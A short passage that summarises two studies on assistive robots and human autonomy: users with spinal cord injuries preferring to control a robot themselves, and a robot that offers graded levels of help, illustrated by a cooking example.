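*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a study in which people with spinal cord injuries either controlled a robot themselves or let it work on its own. After three weeks, those who controlled it were more satisfied on average, although it took them more effort. These people wanted to do things for themselves, which isn't quite the same as wanting to do things for others. But if people will put up with extra effort to get their own drink, some of them would probably do the same to get one for a friend.

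A machine can also help with a task without taking it over. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) describes a robot with four increasing levels of help: encouragement, hints, direct instructions and gestures. The robot gives only as much help as the person needs to finish the task. If Ana had a broken wrist, a robot that could also use a knife might chop the fennel and lift the pans while she tasted the sauce and decided whether it needed salt.
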